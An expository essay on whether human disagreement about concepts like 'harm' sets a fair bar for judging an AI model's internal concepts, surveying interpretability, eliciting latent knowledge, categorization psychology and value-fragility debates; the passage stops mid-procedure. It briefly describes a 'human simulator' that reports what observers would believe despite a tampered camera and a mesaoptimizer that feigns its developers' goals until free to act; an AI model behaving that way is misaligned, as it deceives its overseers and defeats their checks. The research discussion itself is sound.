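# Human disagreement about concepts as a standard for judging machine concepts

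## What is compared when a machine's concept is matched to a human one

A concept is whatever a person or system uses to decide which things fall under a word or idea, such as "furniture" or "harm". People who share a word do not always apply it to the same things, and one person may answer differently when asked twice. AI safety researchers who want to identify a trained system's goals try to match the concepts inside it to human ones, and they need a standard for when a match is good enough. One obvious candidate is how closely people's concepts match each other. Whether that standard is high enough, and which people should set it, are open questions.

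Suppose an inspector is examining a language model before its release. Every text the model processes produces a long list of numbers inside it. She finds a weighted sum of those numbers, which researchers call a direction, that is high for requests about making nerve gas and low for requests about making soup. She labels the direction "harm" and then notices that the model, when it plans, avoids options that raise this sum. If her label is right, this is very good news. But the direction may track something that only overlaps with harm on the prompts she tried, and she may not find out until the model encounters a case where the two differ.

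*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a harm direction for each layer, or processing stage, of a model. The experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts labelled for harmfulness. On harmful prompts, the cosine between the model's internal state and the direction starts near zero, rises through the middle layers and ends at about 0.4 or more. On benign prompts, it averages around zero. The pattern held in four model families, which is decent evidence of something stable. But such a study relies on labels to identify harmful prompts, so the direction reflects whatever the labellers took harm to be.

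The inspector might also have found a neighbouring concept. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence that models represent the harmfulness of an instruction and their own refusal at different positions in the text. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction can change whether it judges an instruction harmful, while pushing it along a refusal direction may leave that judgement unchanged. A well-trained model refuses most harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal would be easy to confuse on ordinary prompts.

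In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a pain direction from 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The direction separated painful situations from matched controls, such as fear and sadness, and promoted pain-related words in the models' output. By those tests, "pain" is a fair label. But the direction responded to harm aimed at the model and not to suffering in the user. The human word covers both, so an inspector could wrongly conclude from the label that the direction registers users' pain.

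### Why reading a goal takes translation

The inspector has to do the labelling to read a goal out of a trained system, because a goal is always about something, and the system represents that something in its own terms. The tutorial *ontology identification* covers the same problem in reverse, which is how a builder can load a goal, such as maximising the amount of diamond, into an agent whose representation of the world is likely to change in unforeseen ways. In this literature, an ontology is the set of things and properties in an agent's model of the world.

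*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. The owner thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the system may have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. Translating the system's model into the owner's terms is fairly simple in this case, since it only requires searching the points for the diamond and checking which of the owner's options its location falls under. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes learning such a map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Training may instead produce what the report calls a human simulator, which outputs whatever a person watching the footage would believe, even when a thief has tampered with the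 camera.

There is little room to dispute where a diamond is, but more room to dispute whether someone was harmed. Two people can agree on everything that happened in a room and still disagree about whether anyone in it was harmed. It is then unclear which human concept of harm the machine's concept should be translated into.

### What one can put side by side

To test her label, the inspector has to compare something she can observe in both people and the machine. Usually this is verdicts on cases, where people and the machine classify the same acts as harm or not. She could also collect similarity judgements by asking which of two acts is more like a third. These show differences that verdicts miss, since two judges may both count theft as harm while one considers it closer to fraud and the other closer to assault. Stated definitions are easy to collect, but a person can sort acts competently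 and define the word badly, and a language model trained on dictionaries can presumably do the reverse. She started with the machine's internal representations, but she has no human direction to compare with the machine's, so in practice she will end up checking the machine's internals against human verdicts.

A good match on one of these need not carry over to another. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, compared word associations. He asked the model Gemini 2.5 Flash 20 times for the first three words that came to mind for each of 25 normatively sensitive concepts, and measured how far its answers were from those of human participants. For 22 of the 25 concepts, the model's answers were on average closer to people's answers than people's answers were to each other. Human answers also varied about 3.4 times as much as the model's. Part of the result may only reflect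 that the model gives typical answers, since a typical answer is closer to most people's answers than those answers are to one another. A system could also produce all the usual associations for a word and still apply the word to acts in an unusual way.

### Extension, conception and agreement

The set of things a concept applies to is its extension. A conception is one individual's understanding of a concept, which may be partial or mistaken. Durstewitz makes much the same distinction between a concept and a conception, which he calls a "concept representation". A man who thinks harm has to be physical may have a mistaken conception of the concept everyone else has, or a good grasp of a narrower concept. His answers alone are not enough to establish which description is correct, and some philosophers hold that something outside the individual determines what his word "harm" refers to.

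Counting answers is easier. In this invented example, Ana and Ben each judge whether ten acts harm someone, then judge them again a month later.

| Act | Ana, first | Ana, second | Ben, first | Ben, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stranger's arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Poisoning a well | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Emptying a pensioner's bank account | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Spreading a true but humiliating story | yes | yes | no | no |
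| Giving a child a painful vaccination | no | yes | no | no |
| Selling cigarettes to an adult | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Reading a diary whose owner never finds out | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Lending a neighbour a ladder | no | no | no | no |
| Watering a friend's plants | no | no | no | no |
| Giving a tourist directions | no | no | no | no |

Between-person agreement is how often two people give the same answer about the same case. Ana and Ben, who each judge the same ten acts twice, agree on eight the first time and seven the second. Retest consistency is how often one person gives the same answer when asked about the same case again. Ana does so on eight of the ten acts and Ben on nine. The four acts on which they disagree or either of them changes an answer are borderline cases. If a machine judges the same ten acts, the between-person agreement can serve as the standard for it, called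 the human baseline. In the first round, the baseline is eight out of ten.

### How close, to whom, on which cases

A claim that a machine's concept matches a human one is incomplete unless it states how close the match must be. It would be odd to require the machine to reproduce all ten of Ana's first answers, since Ana herself doesn't reproduce them all a month later. Whether eight out of ten is enough depends on what the machine will do with the concept and which two acts it gets wrong.

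The human standard also depends on which people are chosen to set it. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 online participants rated the same 150 prompts to an AI system for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and those who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. These differences are small and don't suggest two camps with separate concepts of harm. Raters' traits on their own explained about 2% of the variance in ratings, while features of the prompts explained about 27%. But the differences are systematic, so a pool of labellers with more people from one group will shift the standard toward that group's ratings.

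The choice of cases probably matters more. Li and colleagues point out that safety datasets tend to over-sample requests that are plainly harmless or plainly terrible. For their own dataset, they aimed for 64% of prompts in the middle of the harm range and only 1% at each end. Raters disagreed most on prompts of middling to fairly high harm, such as a question about which tools the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. In the table, Ana and Ben agree every time on the six clear acts, but only half the time in the first round on the four borderline ones. A developer could therefore raise or lower the baseline for a machine just by changing the mix of cases.

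### What formal work takes for granted

One might hope that the theory of eliciting a model's knowledge would settle some of this. Mostly it starts further along. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent the world as one causal model and the agent's beliefs about it as another. An honest answer to a question about a variable Y is then the value that the agent's own model makes most probable, given what the agent observes:

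P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations), for every other value y′.

The definition needs Y to be in the agent's model, which Friedl and colleagues secure by assuming that the two models "share the same set of variables". They also assume that a question refers unambiguously to its variable, in a language common to developers and agent. They list both assumptions among the paper's limitations and ask what an honest answer would be if the variable mapped to nothing in the agent's model. Their main result is that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when the feedback in training is perfect. Because this result already assumes shared variables, agreement on what "harm" means would not solve the problem.

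Other work allows the machine's variables to differ from the human's but assumes that a translation exists. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a linear map from the model's features to the human's. The post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* posits a function c from states of the AI's world-model to states of the human's, and notes that "tree" may have no counterpart in the AI's model. In both, "the human" has a single model. Ana and Ben might each need a different map, and the formalism doesn't specify which to use.

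Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave out borderline cases. They want correct answers only where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood the situation, so they do not ask the system to decide whether an object assembled atom by atom is really a strawberry. They argue that nobody needs to settle such cases if the world is going well, because something has already gone wrong once it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy. This is a serious argument that disagreement about borderline cases matters less than it seems to, but it relies on people agreeing about the clear cases and on a powerful system keeping the world in a state where those cases stay clear.

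In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent must account for everything that connects the observables, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. The first agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the second's, whatever latent the second uses, exactly when the first agent's latent can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Both are necessary because the second agent might use either X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent. Their standard example is temperature. It can be worked out from any chunk of a gas at equilibrium, and the fine details of separate chunks are independent once the temperature is known.

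Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts largely converge in practice, and cite how few examples babies need to learn a word. Harm may not resemble temperature in the required way, and even if it does, a shared variable does not determine where a word applies. Two people can agree on the temperature of a bath to a tenth of a degree and disagree about whether it is hot.

At least four views of this standard are possible. The first is that a machine's concept is good enough once it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. The second is that this level of agreement is too low for a powerful system, because slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when something pursues them with extreme power (the claim of value fragility). The third is that people share one concept but apply it differently, so the machine should match the concept rather than their answers.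 The fourth is that no single human concept exists to serve as the standard, so anyone who compares a machine with "us" has to choose particular people and defend that choice.

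## How far people agree with each other and with themselves

How demanding the human baseline is depends on how often people agree, which psychologists have measured since the 1970s. Most of their experiments use everyday categories such as fish, tools and furniture. The results may not carry over to moral judgements, but everyday categories have the advantage that people have little at stake in whether, say, bookends are furniture, so their disagreements are unlikely to come from political or moral disputes.

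### Clear cases and borderline cases

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the item belonged in the category. The items paired with "science" included chemistry, dentistry, linguistics and advertising. The students answered the same questions again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category.

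The students agreed with each other and kept to their answers when an item was highly typical of a category or unrelated to it, such as a chair or a cucumber as furniture. They disagreed and often reversed themselves on items in between, such as bookends. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that 17% of answers in the experiment differed from the majority answer to the question, and that students changed their answer on 12% of questions. A replication by Hampton, Dubois and Yeh found 19% and 10%.

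The 17% has to be converted into a rate of agreement between students before it can be compared with retest consistency. If a share p of the students is in the minority on a question, two students picked at random disagree about it with a probability of roughly 2p(1 − p). If every question had split the students 83 to 17, two students would have agreed about 71% of the time. If the students had been unanimous on most questions and evenly split on the rest, two students would have agreed about 82% of the time. The true figure is between these two, and retest consistency was 88%, so the students agreed with themselves more than with each other, though the gap may be fairly small.

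Typicality explains much of this pattern. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the 1978 data and found that the chance of a "yes" mostly rose with an item's typicality, as if people said "yes" to whatever was similar enough to their idea of the category. The systematic exceptions included items that looked like members but were not members by nature, which tended to be rated more typical than their chance of a "yes" would suggest. For instance, people rate bats as moderately typical of birds, but very few count them as birds.

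Hampton also describes an earlier experiment in which people read about an animal born to two zebras that, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third judged that it was really a zebra. Everyone had the same facts, and the animal wasn't halfway along a scale of zebra-likeness. People seem to have disagreed about whether parentage or appearance determines if an animal is a zebra.

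### Different thresholds and different criteria

Two people who disagree about whether hiking is a sport may both think a sport has to be strenuous but differ in how much exertion they require. They then share a criterion but have different thresholds. Or they may have different criteria, such as exertion for one and rules and competition for the other. It can take a set of answers, rather than a single one, to tell these cases apart.

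Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, start from the observation that people who share a criterion should rank items in the same order. If the criterion for a sport is exertion, anyone lenient enough to call darts a sport should also call hiking one. Every sport on a strict person's list will then also be on a lenient person's list. If some people accept darts but reject hiking and others do the reverse, no single order fits them all.

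Their model allows for both kinds of difference, and for some randomness in each answer. The probability that person c, who belongs to group g, accepts item i is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_g(β_gi − θ_c))).

Here β_gi is how well the item meets the group's criterion, θ_c is the person's threshold, and α_g sets how sharply answers switch from "no" to "yes" around that threshold. The researchers fit the model with one to five groups, without specifying who belongs to which, and check whether the extra groups improve it enough to justify including them. If one group is enough, differences in threshold account for the disagreement.

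Verheyen and Storms applied the model to 250 first-year psychology students at the University of Leuven, who judged 24 items in each of eight categories. *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* (Hampton and Passanisi, 2016) reports that for five of the eight categories, the model fitted better with two or more groups of students than with one. For sports, one group accepted darts, chess and billiards about 80% of the time and hiking only 40%, while the other group showed the reverse pattern. The students all studied the same subject at the same university, so the split didn't require a large difference in background.

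It is less certain which criteria the groups used. Hampton (2020), in *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts*, calls the evidence on this point weak, because the students never said which features mattered to them and the researchers had to infer these afterwards from the items each group accepted.

If people differ only in their threshold for applying a concept, a machine can match the human concept by adopting their shared ranking of examples and setting its threshold somewhere in the human range. If they differ in criteria, the machine can't match everyone's ranking at once, and averaging the two groups' rankings may produce one that nobody uses.

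When people changed their own judgments about whether an item belonged to a category, earlier researchers mostly explained it as a shift in the person's threshold. Verheyen and colleagues tested this in 2019 by asking 60 Leuven students to judge 132 item-category pairs twice, about a month apart. Three of the categories were ordinary nouns (fish, sports and tools) and three were defined by a goal, such as things to rescue from a burning house. Most items were chosen to be borderline.

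The students changed their answer on 16% of questions about the ordinary categories and 19% of those about the goal-based ones. Only eight items, including goldfish, tennis and hammer, had no changed answers. The count is low partly because a single change among the 60 students was enough to rule an item out. If every student had just a 2% chance of changing an answer, all 60 would keep theirs only about 30% of the time.

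Verheyen and colleagues then ran the mixture model on both sessions and found that 73% of students moved from one criteria group to the other for at least one category. A student might, for example, think of fish as a zoologist would in one session and as a cook would in the other. Each student could move in any of six categories, and 67 of the 360 possible moves occurred, or about 19%. Verheyen and colleagues think their percentages overstate how common such changes are, because they picked categories in which people were already known to use different criteria.

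Some students may also have changed groups by chance, since their grouping depended on 20 to 24 answers. The model's assignments for those who moved usually had high confidence, which makes this less worrying, but they could still be wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a person's criteria sometimes change, though it gives a much rougher idea of how often.

### Counting the versions of a concept

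In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how many versions of a concept exist in a population. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Half the participants each answered questions about one of ten animals, such as "finch", and the other half each answered questions about one of ten American politicians, so about 90 people worked on each target.

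The other nine animals make 36 pairs. For each pair, such as a whale and a penguin, the participant chose which animal was more similar to a finch. Every pair came up twice, and each time the participant also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

Each participant's 36 choices form a string of zeros and ones, and a clustering model groups participants with similar strings. The number of groups isn't fixed in advance. A grouping scores higher if people in the same group gave similar answers, and lower if it uses many groups. Without this penalty, the model could fit the answers perfectly by putting each person in their own group, which wouldn't show who answers alike.

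The model also needs an assumption about noise, because people with the same concept could still give different answers through carelessness. Marti and colleagues based the noise level on the repeated questions, which participants answered the same way 88% of the time. In the model, the probability of a given answer within a group is drawn from a Beta(ε, ε) distribution. Two answers from the same group then match with probability (1 + ε)/(1 + 2ε), which is 0.88 when ε is 0.16.

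With these settings, the model found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was between 14% and 70% for the animals, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

A sample of 90 people will probably miss some rare groups, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. If many of the species in a sample turn up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. In its basic form, the estimate is

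S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂),

where S is the number of groups observed, n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. Suppose that 90 people fall into eight groups, four with one member and two with two members. The estimate is then about 12 groups in the population. Marti and colleagues used a version with a further correction and got estimates from about 5 to 50, which they summarise as at least ten to thirty variants of even common nouns.

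Marti and colleagues consider this estimate conservative, since more questions might reveal more differences, but it could also be too high. It depends heavily on groups with one member, and a participant who answered carelessly could easily end up in a group alone. It also depends on the 88%, which comes from questions repeated within a single session, when people can remember what they answered a few minutes earlier. Hampton reports that in experiments by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, the correlation between a person's two sets of typicality judgements fell over the first 24 hours and then levelled off. If similarity judgements also drift over a day or more, the model counts some ordinary instability as a difference between concepts, and the true number of groups is smaller. Marti and colleagues examine other noise levels in their supplementary materials, but measuring the drift would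 require a retest on another day.

People with different "variants" of a concept differ in their judgments of similarity, but they may still apply the word to the same things. None of the questions asked whether anything was a finch, for example, so people in different groups may agree about which birds are finches. Participants also fell into many groups for "Joe Biden", though presumably almost all of them agreed on which man the name applies to. In the terms used here, the experiment found many conceptions but does not show how many different extensions go with them.

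A further experiment asked 1,000 people yes-or-no questions about features instead of similarity, such as whether a finch is smart, and again repeated each question in the same session. Retest consistency was 86%, and the model estimated 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split on whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree more about what "graceful" means than about seals.

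They also report that the numbers of groups per word in the two experiments had a cosine similarity of 0.92. This is weaker support than it looks, because any two lists of positive numbers that don't vary much will have a high cosine, even if the words with many groups in one list have few in the other. The more useful result is that a different task produced a similar range.

### What the 50% figure can mean

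Marti and colleagues found that between-person reliability was 50%, against 88% for the same person asked twice. They take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as agree about a typical judgement. That would be startling if taken literally, because each question had two possible answers, so people who flipped coins would also agree 50% of the time.

The figure is hard to accept as plain agreement. The main text gives a range of 33% to 62% across words, but no formula. With about 90 people per word, plain agreement between pairs can't average 33%, so that number must come from some other measure. Agreement on a two-choice question is lowest when people split evenly. If 45 people choose each answer, 2 × (45 × 44)/2 = 1,980 of the 4,005 pairs agree, or about 49%.

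The average of 50% would be odd too, because it would require nearly even splits on almost every question, including whether a finch is more like a robin or a whale. Yet Marti and colleagues plot questions on which 80% to 100% of people gave the same answer.

The figure may be corrected for chance, so that 0 means no better than coin flips and 100% means perfect agreement. A corrected score of 50% would then mean plain agreement of about 75%, and the range of 33% to 62% would mean about 67% to 81%. That would be close to what McCloskey and Glucksberg's data imply for category membership. This is a guess, and other measures could also give 33%. If it is right, the 50% and the 88% are on different scales, and the gap between how often people agree with each other and how often they agree with their own earlier answers is much smaller than 38 points.

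So the 50% shouldn't be used as a human baseline. A developer who used it as one would conclude that a machine answering at random agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

### Whether people notice

Marti and colleagues compared participants' guesses about agreement with the actual share of people who gave each answer, so this comparison doesn't depend on the doubtful figure. When actual agreement was anywhere from almost zero to about 80%, participants guessed that roughly two-thirds of people would agree with them. Their guesses rose only for the answers with the highest agreement. Guesses and actual agreement were still somewhat correlated (rank correlation 0.45).

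Marti and colleagues describe this as a strong bias towards believing that others share one's concepts. That clearly fits people in a minority, who mostly thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody had given the same answer. Some of the most extreme cases may be slips, since someone who meant to choose the penguin but clicked on the whale would still expect others to choose the penguin. But slips can't explain why the line is flat across most of the range.

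People can underestimate agreement as well as overestimate it. A guess of two-thirds is too high for an answer that 30% of people share and too low for one that 95% share. People seem not to know which of their answers are unusual. This matters if a developer relies on a few people to say which cases are clear, because a confident judge may not realize that others would disagree. It would be better to put the same cases to many people and count how many give each answer.

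### Definitions and drawings

Some more recent work avoids yes-or-no questions altogether. Durstewitz, working with Denis Buehler, asked 125 people to define nine concepts, including "plant", "jacket" and "game", in 100 to 150 characters each. A language model turned every definition into a vector, so that definitions with similar meanings pointed in similar directions. The dissimilarity δ of two definitions is half of one minus the cosine between their vectors. For each concept, they then fitted

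δ_ij = α + a_i + a_j + ε_ij,

where α is the average dissimilarity, a_i and a_j are how far persons i and j tend to be from everybody else, and ε_ij is whatever is peculiar to the pair. "Sharedness" is 1 − α, and "idiosyncrasy" is the part of the variation between pairs that comes from the two personal terms.

Sharedness ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". Even definitions of unrelated things score well above zero, so these figures don't mean 79% or 85% agreement. Definitions of a rose and a jacket had an average cosine of 0.330, equivalent to about 0.67 on the sharedness scale. Two people's definitions of "plant" were on average slightly less alike than a definition of a rose and one of a flower. Broad concepts had the lowest sharedness in each of the three domains tested, which fits earlier findings that people converge less on broad categories than on ordinary ones. "Harm"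 is also a broad concept, but a study of plants and games can't show that it follows the same pattern.

Idiosyncrasy ranged from 0.646 for "game" to 0.725 for "jacket". Each person defined each concept only once, so these scores can't separate stable personal disagreement from one-off variation. Someone who wrote one odd sentence about jackets would be far from all the other participants and raise the score, even if they wrote something ordinary the next day. About 81% of the participants were not native English speakers, so some definitions may have been unusual partly because of the writer's English.

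Durstewitz and Buehler also checked whether a person's definition of a concept predicted which of two descriptions they would find more typical of it. For "plant", the options were an oak in a wild forest and an orchid in a pot. The person's own definition predicted the choice 63.0% of the time, and another participant's definition predicted it nearly as often, at 60.6%, where chance was 50%. People who saw a question twice gave the same answer 89.3% of the time, but the repeats were in the same session, and Durstewitz and Buehler warn that participants may have remembered their answers.

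Hampton and Passanisi had found an even weaker link. They asked Italian students to rate how typical items were of six categories and how important features were to the same categories. Pairs of students who agreed about the items were no more likely than other pairs to agree about the features. This held across five samples. Random answers don't explain it, because which students resembled each other on each task stayed fairly stable from one session to the next. Hampton later reported two studies in which the link appeared under certain conditions. Still, asking people for a definition looks like a poor substitute for asking them to sort cases.

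Drawings avoid words but have their own problems. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.6 billion sketches of 344 concepts by players in 236 countries and territories. The sketches come from QuickDraw, an online game where players have 20 seconds to draw something while a neural network tries to recognise it. Pera and colleagues grouped the sketches of each concept by visual similarity and found a median of two common forms per concept. Doughnuts had one form, while pizza had two, a slice and a whole pizza. Fish also had two, because some people drew them facing left and others facing right.

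People who draw a concept differently mostly still agree on what the word applies to. Someone who draws a slice is unlikely to deny that a whole pizza is pizza. The visual groups also follow shape more than meaning. For example, the group closest to the pizza slice was one for triangles.

The comparison between countries is more informative. Pera and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of countries drew the concepts, and compared the results with cultural distances based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and beliefs. The sketches matched these distances 32% more closely than a measure based on words did. The word-based measure is a rather weak baseline, because it compared translations into each country's main language and so could hardly distinguish two countries that share a language. Also, about 41% of the sketches came from the United States. Still,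 the result suggests that what people picture when they hear a word varies systematically with culture, and studies of students at a single university will miss this variation.

### How much of the disagreement is stable

The most secure finding is that people agree about clear cases. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had 253 people adjust cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, and 684 others rate the results. Raters disagreed more about whether the ambiguous faces were positive or negative. But when they rated how happy a face was, their ratings varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. Because the happy faces were clear cases, Liu and colleagues conclude that people differ in the concept itself and don't just struggle with ambiguous examples. The ratings were on a sliding scale, however,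 and two people can disagree about how happy a face is while both call it happy, so this result is compatible with agreement about clear cases.

Disagreement about borderline cases can reflect both lasting differences between people and individuals changing their minds. Experiments that tested the same people on separate days give the best evidence of how much each contributes. Besides Barsalou's typicality ratings, these include two experiments that Francis Bellezza published in 1984, which Hampton and Passanisi describe. People listed category members or gave definitions, then did so again a week later.

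| Task | Time between sessions | Same person twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging membership (McCloskey and Glucksberg) | About a month | 88% same answer | About 71–82% same answer |
| Rating typicality (Barsalou) | More than a day | Correlation of about .8 | .3 to .6 |
| Listing members (Bellezza) | A week | .69 | .44 |
| Giving definitions (Bellezza) | A week | .48 | .22 |

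In every row, people agree more with their own earlier answers than with other people's. If everyone had the same concept and answered with the same random error, the two columns would be equal. The gap therefore suggests stable differences between people.

If a person's answers consist of a part everyone shares, a stable personal part and a part that changes each time, the correlation between different people estimates the shared part, and the correlation between one person's two sessions estimates the shared and personal parts together. By this rough calculation, about 44% of the variation in listing members is shared, 25% is stable and personal, and 31% changes from week to week. For definitions, the figures are 22%, 26% and 52%.

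The same reasoning applies to disagreements about membership. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students disagreed with each other on about 18% to 29% of questions and with their own earlier answers on 12%. Instability alone would produce about 12 points of disagreement between people, so roughly a third to three-fifths of the disagreement reflects stable personal differences. In the replication by Hampton and his co-authors, that share is about half to two-thirds. These figures come from lists with many borderline items, and they would probably be higher in a more varied group than college students. If students remembered their first answers, the stable share would also look larger than it is.

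Part of the stable difference between people could come from how they approach the task and not from their concepts, for instance if some people are strict about every category. Hampton and Passanisi checked this by comparing categories. Two students who gave similar typicality ratings for sports were slightly more likely to give similar ratings for science, but their similarity on sports in one session predicted their similarity on sports in the other much better. Hampton and Passanisi's results therefore suggest that most of the stable difference in their study was specific to the category.

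## The view that matching people as well as they match each other is enough

The students who disagreed about whether bookends are furniture all knew what furniture was. If people can differ this much over a word and still count as understanding it, it seems unfair to demand more agreement from a machine. On this view, the inspector can accept her label once the model's judgments of harm differ from people's no more than people's differ from each other's. The fullest argument for this tolerance is about values, so applying it to words takes a further step.

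### Values as a region

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad and permanent. One claim she disputes is value fragility.

Her first premise is that people would probably still have somewhat different values after reflecting for as long as they liked. "Human values" would then be a region in the space of possible values, with different people at different points in it.

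Her second premise is that even one person could end up at several places in this region, depending on fairly arbitrary details of how they reflected. Suppose a man's values would depend on which of two philosophers he read first. A slightly misaligned AI might have exactly the values he would have reached by reading the other one first. He could hardly call that a catastrophe, since he might easily have come to endorse those values himself.

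Grace infers that an AI whose values fall inside the region would be no worse, in expectation, than a future decided by humans other than oneself. Since the region includes some appalling people, this holds only if the AI is no more likely than a person to end up near them. Grace allows an exception for someone who thinks a future based on her own values would be vastly better than one based on anybody else's, and who expected to control a small share of the future. She would lose a lot if an AI took that share. Grace doubts that these conditions hold, and thinks that anyone who meets them should worry about more general problems than AI.

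The comparison with other humans is less reassuring if a single AI ends up in charge. At present, billions of people have to bargain with each other, so no one person's values decide the future. A dominant AI would have to be compared with a dominant human, and most people would object to any human in that position. The argument fits better with the world Grace describes, which has many superintelligent systems with imperfectly human goals. In that world, someone who heard about the intentions of one of these systems couldn't guess whether it was an AI or a person.

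She adds that values outside the human range might also be tolerable if incentives keep those who hold them from behaving badly. Most people with vicious aims do nothing too objectionable, because they wouldn't benefit from it. She expects incentives to work for some values in more capable creatures too, but for a smaller range of them.

If all this is right, pessimists have to show that developers can't get close enough to aligning an AI perfectly, not just that nobody can do it perfectly. Grace points out that nobody knows how close they need to get.

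### Learning values from examples

Grace uses d for the distance between an AI's values and the human-like values its developers wanted. She knows of two things that could make d large. One is that training uses a finite number of examples, so the AI will generalise from them imperfectly. The other is that training might produce a "misaligned mesaoptimizer", a system with its own goals that pretends to share its developers' goals until it is free to act. She concedes that in that case d could be almost anything and is probably unacceptable. If developers avoid producing such a system, she finds it plausible that d is very small.

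Her reason is that people may also learn many of their values from examples. A child sees what adults praise and punish and has to generalise from that. If much of the variation in human values comes from this process, we might expect a machine that learns in a similar way to differ from people about as much as they differ from each other. Developers could then reduce the difference further by supplying more data.

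It is reasonable to guess that a machine's concepts will differ from people's about as much as people's differ from each other, but they may differ in other ways. What a learner concludes from examples depends partly on the learner. Children have similar brains, bodies and needs, which often lead them to the same conclusion when the examples allow several. A machine that lacks these could be as close to the average person as most people are and still differ in a way that no person does. For instance, people disagree about how badly a humiliating story harms someone, but hardly anyone thinks, as a machine might, that a death stops mattering if nobody finds out about it.

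Grace's other evidence comes from pictures of faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, and someone who writes down human values from memory may leave out something just as important, such as boredom. Image generators learn from photographs instead, and almost none of the faces they produce are blatantly abnormal, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. She suspects that the belief in value fragility dates from a time when people expected to write values down by hand. She also doesn't know how to describe a difference in values that is small enough to survive a lot of training and yet disastrous. She asks whether it would be a disaster if an AI valued satisfaction slightly more relative to joy than it should. She counts her difficulty in describing such a difference as only minor evidence, which seems right, since people often don't foresee failures.

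### What "human values" might mean

Matthew Barnett has challenged the same pessimism, which he breaks down into four claims: there is something called human values, humans broadly share it, it would be catastrophic if AIs lacked it, and it is an extremely narrow target that takes exceptional effort to hit. He thinks "human values" can mean at least three things, and that for each meaning, one of the claims fails.

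It could mean what individuals pursue for themselves and their families, such as wealth, status and happiness. But people don't share these objectives, because each person wants these things for different people. Individual objectives are also lost when people die, and almost everyone alive a century ago is now dead, so if losing a particular set of them were catastrophic, the passage of time would be too.

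It could also mean the rules that let people live together, such as those against murder and theft. People broadly share these rules, but Barnett doesn't think they are a narrow target. He finds it plausible that many alien civilisations would come up with a rule against stealing, even if they had little else in common with humans.

Or it could mean the values of a particular culture, including its tastes and customs. These are more specific, but cultures change all the time, and it isn't clear why another change would be catastrophic. If the change were big enough to damage laws and institutions, Barnett thinks people's real worry would be about the rules for living together.

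One reply to Barnett is that an AI might have a rule against murder that doesn't protect humans. People have never applied "do not murder" to animals, and those who commit atrocities have usually denied that their victims were fully persons. Barnett answers that AIs will learn from human data and enter a legal system that already treats humans as persons. He also stresses that he is only denying that respect for human life is an extremely narrow target, not predicting that AIs will have it.

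The reply still identifies a weakness in his argument. Two agents can accept the same rule in the same words and apply it to different beings, because they differ on who counts as a person. Even if a rule against murder is easy to arrive at, the usual understanding of whom it protects may not be. Barnett's three meanings also leave out what people would value after long reflection. Grace's region consists of those values, and someone who believes in a narrow target could well mean them.

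### Replacing a human judge

People already rely on the human baseline when they replace annotators, the people who label data, with language models. A company that wants 50,000 comments labelled as harmful or harmless would otherwise hire people who disagree with each other. If a model agrees with them as often as another person would, the company has little reason to demand more.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned this idea into a statistical procedure that requires at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 labelled items. Suppose that Ana, Ben, a third annotator named Cleo and a model all label the same 100 comments as harmful or harmless.

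1. Leave Ana out. For each comment, work out what share of the remaining annotators agree with the model, and what share agree with Ana.
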